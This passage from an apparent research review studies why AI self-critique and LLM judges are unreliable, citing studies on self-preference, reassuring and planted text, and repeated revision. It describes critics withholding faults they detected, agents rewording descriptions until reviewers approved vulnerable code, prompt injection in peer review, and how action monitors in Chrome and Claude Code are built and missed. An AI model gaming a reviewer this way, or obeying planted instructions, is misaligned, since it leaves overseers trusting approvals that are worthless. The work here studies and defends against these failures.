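| Qwen2.5 72B | Mathematics (MATH-500) | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Long reading passages (QuALITY) | 35.3% | +6.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Long reading passages (QuALITY) | 33.5% | −7.6 points |
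| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN) | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

Larger models tend to have the largest surpluses, as earlier studies also found, although the figure for Qwen2.5 72B rests on only 20 questions. On the reading passages, too, the control results match Mahbub and Feng's findings about which models have the problem. Llama 4 Scout keeps a surplus, while the two small models favour others' mistakes over their own.

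The last row is the most surprising, because the recognition explanation began with GPT-4 on news summaries. With the control in place, GPT-4 favored its own losing summaries less than those of other models. This may reflect a difference in quality. The substitutes came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, and the matching only guarantees that both summaries lost to the same rival, so GPT-4's summary may have lost by a wider margin. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, particularly for tasks without a clear right answer, where other language models judged which answer was better.

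Even with this control, a judge that wrongly answered B might favour its own answer over a substitute's wrong answer of C because it still rates B as correct, regardless of who wrote the answer. To test this, the team repeated the analysis using only substitutes with the same wrong answer as the judge. They report broadly similar results with more statistical noise. The remaining preference could still be for a style of argument that the judge learned to favour in training and also uses in its own answers.

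They also tested whether having the judge reason step by step before voting helps, with mixed results. For Qwen2.5 7B, the surplus rose from 9.4 to 18.9 points in mathematics but fell from 10.3 points to below zero on general knowledge. Khullar and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they changed how much reasoning they allowed, although the two teams measured different biases.

Most of these judges are now old. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied 20 models, many of them newer, and used a different control. They paired answers that two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had scored as about equally good, and counted how often each judge chose its own answer in both orders of presentation. They then subtracted a baseline, the rate at which the judge chose a given answer when neither was its own. Eight models favoured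 their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed almost no difference. The results ranged from 31 percentage points above baseline for LongCat-Flash-Chat to 23 below for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

That baseline corrects for how decisive a judge is, but not for the kind of answer it prefers, so a judge that prefers long answers and also writes them would still appear to favour itself. Even so, the spread is evidence against the idea that language models in general favour their own answers. A developer who wants to know whether a particular model does so will have to test it.

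### Does the control reach self-attribution bias?

Roytburg and colleagues object to comparisons that don't separate the effect of judging one's own answer from the difficulty of the question. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the experiments by Khullar and colleagues, in which the same model rates the same patch in two places, so the problem is equally hard both times. Confusion about the problem could make both ratings noisy, but it can't by itself explain why one is regularly more favorable than the other.

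The two sets of experiments also use mostly different formats. The prompts that Roytburg and colleagues print include both answers in the evaluator's instructions, without saying who wrote them. This is close to the fresh-context baseline, where self-attribution bias should be absent. A model could therefore score perfectly on their test and still be too lenient when asked, in the next message, to judge a plan it has just written.

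The objection does have some force against one part of the argument, the claim that the bias is strongest on a model's own output, because that claim compares different patches, some by the reviewing model and some by others. A model may be less sure about the patches it got wrong itself, and the format may shift a less certain rating more easily. A test to rule this out would put other models' patches that fail in the same way in the reviewing model's turn and check whether the ratings rise as much. The grid of models rating one another's patches comes close to this test, but Khullar and colleagues do not describe matching the patches by outcome.

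There is good evidence, at least in short conversations, that where an action is placed changes a model's verdict on it. Some models also prefer their own answers because they wrote them, but only on some tasks and by much less than the early studies suggested. The first result matters more for self-critique, because a critic that reviews a single plan has no rival answer to compare it with.

### People do something similar

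People also go easier on their own reasoning. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2015) showed this with a trick. The researchers asked 237 people to choose and explain an answer to each of five logic problems. They then showed them each problem again, with their own earlier answer and an answer and argument from somebody else, and let them change their minds.

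For one problem, the researchers presented the participant's own argument as another person's, and the reminder showed an answer that the participant had never given. Of the participants, 53% later said they had noticed the switch, and the researchers excluded their results. Of the rest, 56% rejected the argument they had written a few minutes earlier. In a second experiment, 58% did.

People who had originally argued for a wrong answer rejected their own argument 66% of the time, compared with 41% for those who had argued for the right one. The participants had become more critical and better at telling good arguments from bad ones. The models that reviewed patches in a fresh context had the same advantage over those that reviewed them in their own turn.

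The experiment doesn't show how much of this is due to authorship, because it changed two things at once. The participants believed that a stranger had written the argument and that they themselves had given a different answer. Trouche and colleagues combined the two changes on purpose, because they occur together in an ordinary dispute. But people examine an argument more closely when they disagree with its conclusion, whoever made it. Khullar and colleagues changed only the placement of the action, and did not lead the model to think that it had proposed something else.

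People also respond to the label, while models mostly do not. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* describes a similar switch in an experiment on life expectancy estimates, where participants saw an arbitrary figure labeled as their own earlier estimate and their real estimate labeled as an adviser's. They gave more weight to the arbitrary figure, so believing that a number was theirs was enough to make them favor it. A model that reads "you wrote this" above a patch in a new conversation rates the patch much as it would rate anyone's, but becomes lenient when the patch appears in its own turn.

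## How a critic is led to raise weak or strawman objections

In its review, the database agent raised one objection, asking for earlier notice to customers. Leniency toward its own work could explain why it did not object to the deletion. But the objections a critic raises also depend on what it reads, its instructions and how many rounds it goes through, and some of these factors would affect a critic that had no part in writing the plan just as much.

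### Three kinds of bad objection

A *weak objection* is true but would not change the decision. The request for a week's notice is weak because the manager would go ahead with the migration whether or not the agent changed step 1.

A *strawman objection* attacks something the plan doesn't say, or the version of the plan that is easiest to defend. Suppose the critic writes that the plan deletes the old copy without making a backup. The agent can immediately answer that step 2 makes one. The plan's fatal fault is that nobody tests the backup before step 4. The objection comes close to that fault but doesn't raise it, and the exchange leaves the manager thinking that the agent has dealt with the deletion.

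A *withheld objection* is a fault that the critic detects but leaves out of its review. If asked directly whether the plan could lose data, the critic would say yes, but its review mentions only the notice. The review reads as it would if the critic had missed the fault, so a reader can't find the omission without questioning the critic another way.

No study seems to have counted strawman objections directly. The closest figures come from Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026). *When AI Agrees Too Much* tested six models on finding security flaws in code. It examined 240 cases in which a model had flagged a file whose known flaw the developers had already fixed, and judged 181 of them to be false alarms. In 40% of the false alarms the model had overlooked a safeguard in the code, and in 39% it had made a false claim about what the code does. These models objected to code that the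 file didn't contain, but nobody answered the objections, and the errors made the reviews harsher. A strawman makes a review more lenient only when someone rebuts it and the judge gives the plan credit for surviving the objection.

### Why a list of answered objections reassures

A manager who reads a review has to work out what it means that the critic found nothing fatal. Let p be the chance, before the review, that the plan has a fatal fault, and let d be the chance that the critic reports such a fault if there is one. If the critic never invents a fatal fault, then after a review that reports none, the chance that the plan has one is

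p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

With p = 0.3, the risk falls from 30% to about 4% with a careful critic (d = 0.9), but only to about 26% with a poor one (d = 0.2).

The manager doesn't know d and has to guess it from the review. Three objections with three answers suggest that somebody read the plan closely, so the manager may assume the critic was careful and estimate the risk at 4% when it is actually 26%. A bare "no problems found" would give the manager less reason to assume this. Without a review, the manager would still estimate the risk at 30% and might have read step 4 personally.

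Some evidence that answers sway a judge comes from scientific peer review, where conferences have begun testing reviews written by language models. Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, found that AI reviewers can mistake appearing to address a limitation for solving it. In *ReviewerToo* (2025), AI reviewers performed worse after authors replied to their criticisms, possibly because the models deferred too much to the replies. *When AI reviews science* (2026) warns that an author could raise a paper's score by confidently disputing the review, even with little evidence.

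But answers don't always help the author. Yang and colleagues also found that trying to argue a weakness away often backfired, while emphasizing strengths worked reliably. An answer can draw attention to the problem it is supposed to settle. All of these judges were models, so the results are weak evidence of how a human manager would react.

### The plan's own account of its risks

Many plans include a section on risks. The database agent might write that customers could miss the notice or that copying could take longer than expected, with a remedy for each. It might also say that the backup protects against data loss.

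The critic then reads this section along with the five steps. The section gives it a list of topics, so it considers whether the remedies are good enough, asks for a longer notice period and finishes. The deletion isn't on the list. The remark about the backup also suggests that somebody has already thought about data loss, so rechecking step 4 seems less necessary.

Experiments have tested how reassuring text affects a critic's readiness to object. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same code samples and changed only the surrounding text. When the prompt stressed the benefit of letting safe code through without delay, the share of vulnerable C and C++ samples that the models caught was, on average, 25 percentage points lower than with a neutral prompt. Stressing the damage a missed flaw could do made almost no difference.

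They also told the models that an automated analysis had already marked the code as safe or as vulnerable, which resembles a plan that includes the claim "we have checked this". Claude Sonnet 4.6's detection rate for vulnerable samples was 28 points lower after the word "safe" than after the word "vulnerable". GPT-5.2's rate was about 9 points higher after "safe", so a reassuring claim can also make a model look harder. The effects were generally stronger for flaws that a model has to reason about than for flaws with a recognisable pattern. The early deletion takes reasoning to find, because each line of the plan looks reasonable and only the order is wrong.

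Alexopoulos and colleagues ran a blunter version, telling models that a file had no flaw of a particular type when it did. GPT-4o-mini flagged 97.2% of the vulnerable files under a neutral prompt, but 3.6% when given the false claim. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 97.4% to 75.5%. Claude Opus 4.5's rate fell from 95.7% to 88.8%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

These high starting figures are misleading, because the models flagged nearly everything. Under the neutral prompt, Opus 4.5 also flagged 88% of the files in which developers had fixed the flaw. In the experiments by Shahriar and colleagues that varied the supposed author of the code, about half of the C and C++ samples that the models flagged were vulnerable. Half of all the C and C++ samples were vulnerable, so flagging samples at random would have done about as well. The surrounding text therefore mostly changed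 how readily a model flagged code and had little effect on its ability to tell good code from bad. That is still a problem for plan review, where a plan goes ahead if the critic raises no objection.

Neither study tested whether a list of risks limits a critic to the risks on it, so that part is still only an argument. It would be easy to test by giving critics the same plan with and without its risk section and counting how many in each group mention the deletion.

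### Instructions in material that the proposer read

Suppose step 4 did come from the instruction planted in the old server's configuration file. When the user asks for a review in the same conversation, that instruction is still in the context, and the critic reads it as a reason for the deletion. Whoever planted it could also have added a sentence to assure reviewers that this order of steps is standard practice. A critic in a fresh context would see step 4 without the instruction or the assurance.

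Researchers have measured how planted text affects a reviewer, again mostly in peer review, where some authors have hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. According to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), the machine-learning conference ICLR now treats this as research misconduct. The effects vary a lot. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) found that very simple instructions could bring acceptance up to 100%. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), an instruction to write a positive review raised the average rating of 1,441 papers by only about 0.35, to 7.21.

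One reason to be cautious about the larger figure is that many of Keuper's models recommended acceptance more than 95% of the time anyway. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports a similar problem: AI reviewers scored rejected papers above the acceptance borderline even before any text was planted, though the papers may have been improved after rejection. If a reviewer accepts nearly everything, planted text can do little to raise the acceptance rate, so a small effect doesn't show that the reviewer resisted it.

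In all these tests, the planted text was part of the work under review. In a self-critique, it could reach the critic through the proposer's history even if the plan contained none of it. The fivefold rise in approvals of insecure patches, described earlier, involved code that models wrote after reading a planted comment, but the comparison was designed to measure the effect of authorship. It is therefore still an inference that the critic inherits planted text from the proposer, although a fairly safe one, since the critic reads whatever is in its context.

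### Objections chosen for their answers

Developers often ask for objections and answers together, as in "list the main risks and explain how you would handle each". The model picks an objection, writes the answer and moves on to the next. If it picks the short notice, it can answer neatly by changing one line of the plan. If it picks a fault such as a new server too small for the database, it has no good answer except to tell the company to buy another server and start again.

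A model could learn to prefer objections that are easy to answer in two ways. Its training may have rewarded responses that looked complete and helpful, and a review in which every problem has a solution looks more complete than one that ends by rejecting the plan. It may also have learned the habit from its training texts, because people who write proposals often include a section on likely objections but seldom include the ones that would defeat the proposal.

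This is only an argument, since no study seems to have compared critics that must answer their own objections with critics that only have to raise them. A researcher could test it by giving both kinds of critic the same faulty plans and counting how many serious faults each names.

The database plan doesn't fit the argument especially well, because its fatal fault is easily fixed by testing the backup before deleting anything. A critic looking for objections that are easy to answer should have raised this one. The argument predicts that a critic will stay silent about faults that are hard to repair, so something else would have to explain why the agent didn't object to step 4.

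### Faults a critic detects but doesn't state

A critic can choose among objections only if it has detected more faults than it reports. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tried to measure whether critics do this. They trained OpenAI models on several tasks, including writing an answer, judging whether an answer has a flaw, and describing a flaw. Because one model learned all three tasks, the researchers expected that if it could detect a flaw in one task, it could also detect it in the others.

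They compared the tasks by using them to pick answers. The model wrote two answers to the same question, and the researchers kept the better one according to one of two methods:

- D is the quality of the kept answers when the model's yes-or-no score decides.
- C is the quality when the model's written criticisms decide, with people (or, for puzzles with known solutions, a program) judging whether each criticism is valid and how severe it is.

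The detection-statement gap is D − C. Suppose 60% of the kept answers are flawless when the yes-or-no score is used to choose them, and 56% when the criticisms are used. The gap is then 4 percentage points, which suggests that the model's score reflected some flaws that its criticisms did not make clear.

The gap was positive for text summaries and a type of logic puzzle, and negative for addition and reading comprehension. For summaries, it stayed roughly constant as the models got larger. The researchers concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they leave out of their criticisms.

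However, a positive gap doesn't prove that the model withheld anything. Saunders and colleagues note that a model might give a summary a low score because it recognises the style of someone who tends to write poor ones, without having a specific flaw in mind. The measurement also favours the criticisms, because the people who check them discard the invalid ones, and this can push the gap below zero. The researchers trained their 2022 models only to imitate human examples and did not reward them for approval, so the result is not evidence about models that learn to withhold criticism because they are rewarded for it.

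Nobody seems to have repeated the measurement with recent models, but the code-review experiments do show that a recent model can correctly flag a vulnerable file for the wrong reason. Alexopoulos and colleagues checked the reasons that models gave for their correct flags. Under the neutral prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 named the real vulnerability in 54% of these cases, and each of the other five models did so in fewer than half. Opus 4.5 also flagged most of the repaired files, so its flags were weak evidence that it had detected anything.

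A test for withheld objections should therefore present the database agent with two plans, the original and a version that tests the backup first. If the agent reports a serious fault only in the original, it has probably detected the early deletion. If its written review still omits the deletion, it withheld the objection.

### When revision silences the critic

Suppose the agent keeps revising the database plan until the critic has no more objections, and the plan has five faults: short notice, an outage on a working day, no estimate of the copying time, the early deletion, and a backup that omits the users' access rights. The critic can name only the first three, and it raises one per round.

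| Round | Objection | Faults left after honest repairs | Faults left if reassurance counts as an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short notice | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | Working day | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | No time estimate | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | None | 2 | 5 |

If the agent fixes the faults the critic names, two remain, including the one that could lose the database. The agent could instead leave the steps unchanged and answer each objection with a sentence, for example that regular customers are used to outages. If the critic accepts these answers, all five faults remain. The manager gets the same empty review in both cases.

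More rounds of review wouldn't help. Honest revision removes every fault the critic can name, then stops with the other faults still in the plan. The first review is therefore more informative than the last. A manager who knows that the critic usually names three out of five faults can infer from three objections that about two more faults remain. The manager can't make this estimate from the final review, because the loop continues until the critic has no objections, however many faults remain.

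*In-context reward hacking* is revision that raises the evaluator's score without raising real quality, with no change to the model's weights. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) compares it with two other ways to exploit an evaluator's mistakes, training a model on the evaluator's scores and best-of-N selection. In a theoretical analysis, Wahi finds no general ranking of the three by how far each moves a system from its starting point, and where the evaluator's mistakes lie also matters.

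Pan and colleagues gave an early demonstration in July 2024, using the essay-editing task mentioned earlier. They started with 23 essays written by people and ran five rounds, with either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 as both author and judge. The judge scored each version from 1 to 10 on grammar, depth, detail, style and overall quality. Three human annotators scored each version on the same criteria, and no annotator saw more than one version of the same essay.

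With GPT-3.5, the model judge and the annotators gave the original essays similar marks. After the revisions, the model's marks were much higher than the annotators', which fell in the last round. Both sets of marks for grammar kept rising. On depth, detail and style, the annotators saw either no further progress or a decline after the first round. GPT-4's marks were also inflated, but less so, and the annotators' marks for its essays rose in the later rounds.

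The researchers then varied how many earlier rounds the author and the judge could each see, either one or three, which gave four combinations. The model's marks clearly diverged from the human ones when both roles saw the same number of rounds, and more so with three than with one. When one role saw three rounds and the other saw one, the difference was not statistically significant, though this could partly be due to a lack of data, since each combination had only 23 essays.

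Pan and colleagues suspect that the author and judge make the same misjudgments because they are the same model, but their results suggest that this can't be the whole explanation. When they had the same model grade each essay without any history, its marks stayed close to the annotators'. That judge would have made the same misjudgments too, so the shared history must have contributed something. This fits the later finding that models judge their own code more accurately in a new conversation.

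### What newer models do under repeated revision

The peer-review study by Yang and colleagues is the clearest recent evidence that revision can get a better review from a critic without improving the substance. An agent rewrote papers in response to AI reviews for up to eight rounds and kept only the changes that improved the review. It could change the abstract, the discussion and how the paper presented its contribution, but not the experiments, figures, proofs or results. In the main experiments, the agent and the reviewer ran on the same model, which was Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5-mini.

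Scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of 10, and 75.1% of the papers gained at least a point. A clearer paper may deserve a somewhat better score, but ordinary polishing didn't account for the gain. The agent raised scores much more by changing how the reviewer interpreted the work, for instance by expanding the discussion or repositioning the paper among earlier studies. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) reports that rewording the abstract alone, about 3.5% of a paper's text, can substantially inflate AI ratings.

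The case in which all five faults remain has a close parallel in code review. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that when an agent kept rewriting the description of a vulnerable code change to answer the reviewer's objections, the reviewer eventually approved 32 of 33 such changes with the vulnerability still in place.

In both studies, the agent was deliberately trying to win approval, so the results show what a critic will accept under pressure and may overstate what happens when an agent revises in good faith. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) argues that the problem can arise without that intent. An agent that keeps revising its own paper according to a closely related model's score can improve what that judge notices without changing the underlying result, unless there is an outside check.

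Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, found a different problem in a more ordinary loop. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite turned pictures of tables into web code, criticised the result and revised it seven times. Each round used only the picture, the latest version and the latest criticism. Kim scored each version's real quality from 0 to 1 by comparing it with a correct version that the model never saw.

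On 476 financial tables, average quality fell from 0.792 to 0.772. About 42% of the tables got worse and 24% got better. On 272 tables from other kinds of documents, the average hardly changed, because gains and losses cancelled out. The model did produce better versions along the way, but its scores did not reliably identify them. Between 37.5% and 49.1% of pairs of different versions got the same score. On the financial tables, picking the highest-scoring version gave worse results on average than keeping the first attempt.

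The criticisms don't seem to have caused the damage. When Kim removed them and just told the model to improve its work, quality fell by the same amount in the 99 tables available for comparison. So a model that has to keep revising may spoil things that were already right. In the database plan, a later round could introduce a sixth fault, and a critic that can't see it would still report no problems.

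Kim also cites a 2026 study by Zhou in which a judge without access to the correct answers passed more and more of a model's work while its accuracy did not change. None of these studies repeats the comparison between shared and separate histories with a current model, so it is unclear whether that part of the 2024 result still holds.

### Showing the critic the action but not the argument for it

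Developers can show the critic what the agent proposes to do but withhold the agent's reasons, its list of risks and the material it read, so that this text can't sway the critic. Telling the critic to disregard the text is less dependable. Shahriar and colleagues tried such instructions against misleading context and found that they didn't prevent the harm.

Removing the text worked better. Alexopoulos and colleagues deleted the descriptions from the 32 vulnerable changes that reviewers had approved, then, where necessary, the accompanying messages and code comments. The reviewers stopped approving 28 of the changes. They had approved the other four even without persuasive text.

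Google uses this approach in Chrome, where a Gemini-based agent can browse and act on web pages for the user. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, that checks each action after the agent has planned it. The critic sees only metadata about the action, not the unfiltered web content that the agent has read. If it decides that the action doesn't serve the user's goal, it vetoes the action and sends feedback to the agent. Parker concedes that this critic has less context, but says it also has "a simpler job". He gives no figures for how often it decides correctly.

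In Claude Code's auto mode, now the default on several of Anthropic's subscription plans, a model decides whether the agent may run a command without asking the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the commands' output or anything else the agent wrote. This is meant to make the reviewer "judge what the agent did, not what the agent said", since an agent might otherwise claim, for example, that the user had already agreed to something.

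Anthropic tested the alternatives on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The reviewer did worse when it could also read the agent's messages and the command output. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when it saw only the commands, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The final design missed about nine of the 52 cases (17%) and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

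In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but took something the user had said as permission. A request to "clean up" a code change, for instance, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. So even when the agent's arguments are removed, a critic can still find reassurance in the user's words.

A critic that sees less also loses information it may need. In auto mode, it would see the command that tests the database backup but not the result, so it couldn't tell whether the test succeeded. It would see a mention of the hosting provider's second copy in the user's messages, but not in a file the agent had read. Anthropic acknowledges that when the agent names a particular job to cancel, the critic can't tell whether the agent found the name in a real search or made it up.

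Both products check actions one at a time, but the fault in the database plan is the order of its steps. A critic that saw only "delete the old copy" would need to know that the test came later to find the fault. For plan review, it makes more sense to show the critic all five steps and the user's requirements, and to leave out the risk section and the justifications. Someone has to decide how to separate the plan from its justifications, which can appear in the same sentence. In "delete the old copy, which the backup makes redundant", the clause about the backup defends the deletion.

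Restricting what the critic sees also doesn't stop an agent from trying again until an action passes. Both systems return a rejected action to the agent, which can then propose another. Anthropic's system stops the agent after three rejections in a row or 20 in total, and turns to the user if one is available. Chrome's agent can hand control back to the user after repeated failures. These limits cap how many tries an agent gets at finding a harmful action that the critic doesn't recognise.

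## Errors that the proposer and the critic share

A critic in a fresh context can still approve the early deletion if it shares the proposer's false assumption that the backup software checks every copy before reporting success. This is a shared error, not collusion, but the manager still learns little from the approval.

### What an approval is worth

Suppose a critic reviews 1,000 plans, 200 of which have a serious flaw, and approves 90% of the sound ones. If it misses 30% of the flaws, it approves 720 sound plans and 60 flawed ones, so 7.7% of the approved plans are flawed, compared with 20% before review. If it misses 80% of the flaws, it approves 160 flawed plans, and 18.2% of the approved plans are still flawed.

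The earlier formula for the risk after a favourable review assumed that the critic approves every sound plan. If p is again the chance that a plan has a flaw, and the critic approves a share m of the flawed plans and a share a of the sound ones, then

risk after approval = p·m / [p·m + (1 − p)·a]

A second critic helps only if it catches flaws that the first one missed:

| Who approved the plan | Sound plans approved | Flawed plans approved | Risk |
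|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has reviewed it | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| One critic that misses 80% | 720 | 160 | 18.2% |
| One critic that misses 30% | 720 | 60 | 7.7% |
| The same critic and a copy that repeats its verdict | 720 | 60 | 7.7% |
| Two critics that each miss 30%, with mostly the same misses | 648 | 48 | 6.9% |
| Two critics that each miss 30%, independently | 648 | 18 | 2.7% |

In the fifth row, the second critic is as good as the first when it works alone, but it misses 80% of the flaws that the first one missed, so the second review adds little. Adding the second critic also raises the number of sound plans rejected from 80 to 152.

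*Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (Brilliant, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, expresses the same idea in bits of evidence. An approval provides log₂(a/m) bits, where a is the share of sound plans the critic approves and m is the share of flawed plans it approves. If the critic approves 90% of sound plans, its approval provides about 1.6 bits when it misses 30% of flawed plans and 0.17 bits when it misses 80%. If it approves 99% of wrong answers, its approval can't provide more than about 0.014 bits. The formula follows from ordinary probability and holds for any critic.

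The preprint's other main result depends on a strong assumption. Let T be whether the output G is correct, S the critic's score, and Z a variable that describes the blind spots of the model family. Write I(T; S | G) for the amount that S tells someone about T once they have read G. Brilliant assumes that S tells nothing more about T once both G and Z are known, and derives

I(T; S | G) ≤ I(T; Z | G)

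The critic's score can't reveal more about correctness than the shared blind spots do. This conclusion rests on an assumption that rules out the critic rereading the problem and noticing something new, which is the usual reason for having a critic. Brilliant says the results are conditional and fail when the critic has outside evidence, such as test results.

Brilliant also concludes that repeated approvals from such a critic carry no more information than one. This doesn't follow from the inequality, which only limits the information in any number of critiques to what Z could reveal. One careless critique may fall well short of that limit, and several may come closer. Whether repetition helps depends on how much of a model's error is random, which experiments on planning give some idea of.

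### The dispute over planning

Planning puzzles suit this question because a program can decide whether a plan works. In Blocksworld, a hand moves blocks one at a time until they match a given arrangement. Each action has preconditions. To pick up a block, for instance, the hand must be empty and nothing can be on top of the block. A program called VAL steps through a plan and finds any action whose preconditions don't hold.

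Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, tested GPT-4 on 100 Blocksworld planning puzzles. GPT-4 also acted as critic under a separate prompt and returned its objections for up to 15 rounds. It solved 40 puzzles with a single attempt, 55 with its own criticism and 88 when VAL, a program that checks whether plans are valid, replaced it as critic. The researchers note that both the extra attempts and the criticism may have contributed to the rise from 40 to 55.

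GPT-4 approved 54 of the 55 final plans that were valid and 38 of the 45 that were not. Invalid plans made up 41% of those it approved and 45% of all final plans, so its approval was almost no evidence that a plan was valid. But 38 out of 45 probably exaggerates how often GPT-4 missed a flaw. The loop stopped as soon as GPT-4 approved a plan, so most final plans were bound to be approved ones. The count leaves out about 250 earlier plans that GPT-4 rejected.

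In December 2025, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported much better results in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*. They used a similar loop of up to ten rounds, with the model as its only critic. The critic read the problem and the plan, and if it rejected the plan, that plan and the criticism went into the prompt for the next attempt. The main model was an October 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved, with the 2023 result for comparison.

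| Task | Model | One attempt | Own critic | Sound checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (2023) | GPT-4 | 40 | 55 | 88 |
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49.8 | 85.5 | 91.5 |
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.0 | 89.5 | – |
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | GPT-4o | 42.8 | 64.2 | – |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 57.2 | 79.5 | 92.7 |
| Blocksworld with misleading names | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 22.3 | 35.2 | 37.3 |
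| Parcel delivery | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.7 | 93.2 | 95.0 |
| Parcel delivery, harder | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 18.9 | 32.8 | 38.8 |

When the critic gave five verdicts per plan and the majority decided, Gemini's result on the 3–5 block puzzles rose further, to 89.3%, close to its result with a perfect checker. On the puzzles with misleading names, the critic also came close to the perfect checker, but planning was a bigger problem than checking, because the model rarely found a valid plan even with perfect feedback.

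### Why the two studies disagree

The critic's instructions made the largest measured difference. Bohnet and colleagues told the critic to take each action in turn, look up its preconditions, check whether they held, and write down the resulting state. They then removed parts of this prompt one after another and measured final accuracy on 1,000 puzzles with 3–7 blocks. The model solved about 56% of these on its first attempt.

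- Full prompt: 79.5%
- Without the formal rules of the puzzle: 74.4%
- Also without the numbered checking procedure: 64.0%
- Also without the request to verify each action: 57.5%

Self-critique barely helped with the last version, which only asked for a careful evaluation. The critic also approved plans sooner, which ended the loop earlier and cut the number of model calls by almost half.

Giving the model the rules can't explain the whole disagreement, since GPT-4 also received a description of them in 2023. That description was in ordinary English, and the prompt let GPT-4 decide how to check the plan. The later study kept the rules in a formal planning language and prescribed the checking procedure.

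Eight worked examples raised the critic's result from 79.5% to 79.7%, which is well within the margin of error. The planner benefited more from examples. It received 16 solved puzzles, whereas GPT-4 had received one, so the critic may have had better plans to start with.

Taking two verdicts per plan instead of one raised accuracy from 79.7% to 84.5%. Ties counted as rejections, so a plan with two verdicts passed only if both were favourable. The gain shows that some of the model's misses were slips that the model caught on a second reading. Taking five verdicts raised accuracy only to 84.6%, which is what one would expect if the remaining misses came mostly from errors that the model makes every time.

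The improvement also depends on the model. The same method gave no improvement on Blocksworld for the smaller Gemma 2 27B, and GPT-4o reached 64.2% with it, not very far above GPT-4's 55% in 2023. Nobody appears to have run the later prompt on the earlier GPT-4, so we can't tell exactly how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from better instructions.

Both results can be right, because the critic has an unusual advantage in Blocksworld. It has a complete and correct list of what each action requires and only needs to apply it carefully. Bohnet and colleagues say their method works without an external source, meaning no outside checker takes part. But the rules come from outside the model, and they leave little room for a false belief about how blocks behave.

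The database agent has no such list. If someone had told it that deleting the old copy requires a successful test restore, the same step-by-step procedure would catch the fault in step 4, even if the model trusted its backup software. But if the model has to write the list itself, it may leave out this rule for the same reason it put the deletion first.

### Self-correction outside planning

On questions without such explicit rules, early results were discouraging. The best-known paper is *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, by Huang and others. According to Bohnet and colleagues' summary, it found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 answered school mathematics and common-sense questions less accurately after reviewing their answers without outside help. Reviews sometimes turned correct answers into wrong ones, and stronger models lost less accuracy.

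A review can fail because the model doesn't know that the answer is wrong, or because it knows but doesn't use that knowledge on its own text. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two by planting the same mistake in two places, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3. In one condition the mistake was in the user's message, and in the other it was in the model's own unfinished reply. Tsui defines the *blind spot* as

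1 − (accuracy after its own mistake) / (accuracy after the user's mistake)

Across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering, the average blind spot was 64.5%. On school mathematics, for example, the models reached the right answer 88% of the time when the mistake came from the user, but only 18% when it appeared to be their own, even though they had the knowledge to correct it. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed 89.3% of the blind spot on average, although it gave the models no new facts.

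This is closer to the self-attribution bias described earlier than to shared error, and a fresh context should help with it. But Tsui planted these mistakes, and models may find it harder to correct the ones they make naturally. In a further test, small Qwen and Llama models fixed only 4.3% to 10.8% of their own uncorrected mistakes when these appeared in the user's message. Tsui treats this as the minimum share that the models had the knowledge to catch, since a different prompt might have brought out more. Even so, for models of this size, presenting natural mistakes as the user's left most of them uncorrected.

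Training has since reduced part of this problem. Tsui found little or no blind spot in models trained to reason at length, whose training texts contain many examples of someone noticing and fixing a mistake. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that after training to check their own solutions, even small models check both their own and other models' solutions much more accurately.

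A model that checks answers better on average may still miss errors that come from its own false beliefs. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) had models assess their own answers and measured how well the assessments separated right from wrong. A Qwen model with seven billion parameters had an AUROC of about 0.89 on science questions, but only about 0.67 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of popular misconceptions. A shared error would produce this pattern, because a model that has learned a misconception will use it both to answer the question and to check the answer.

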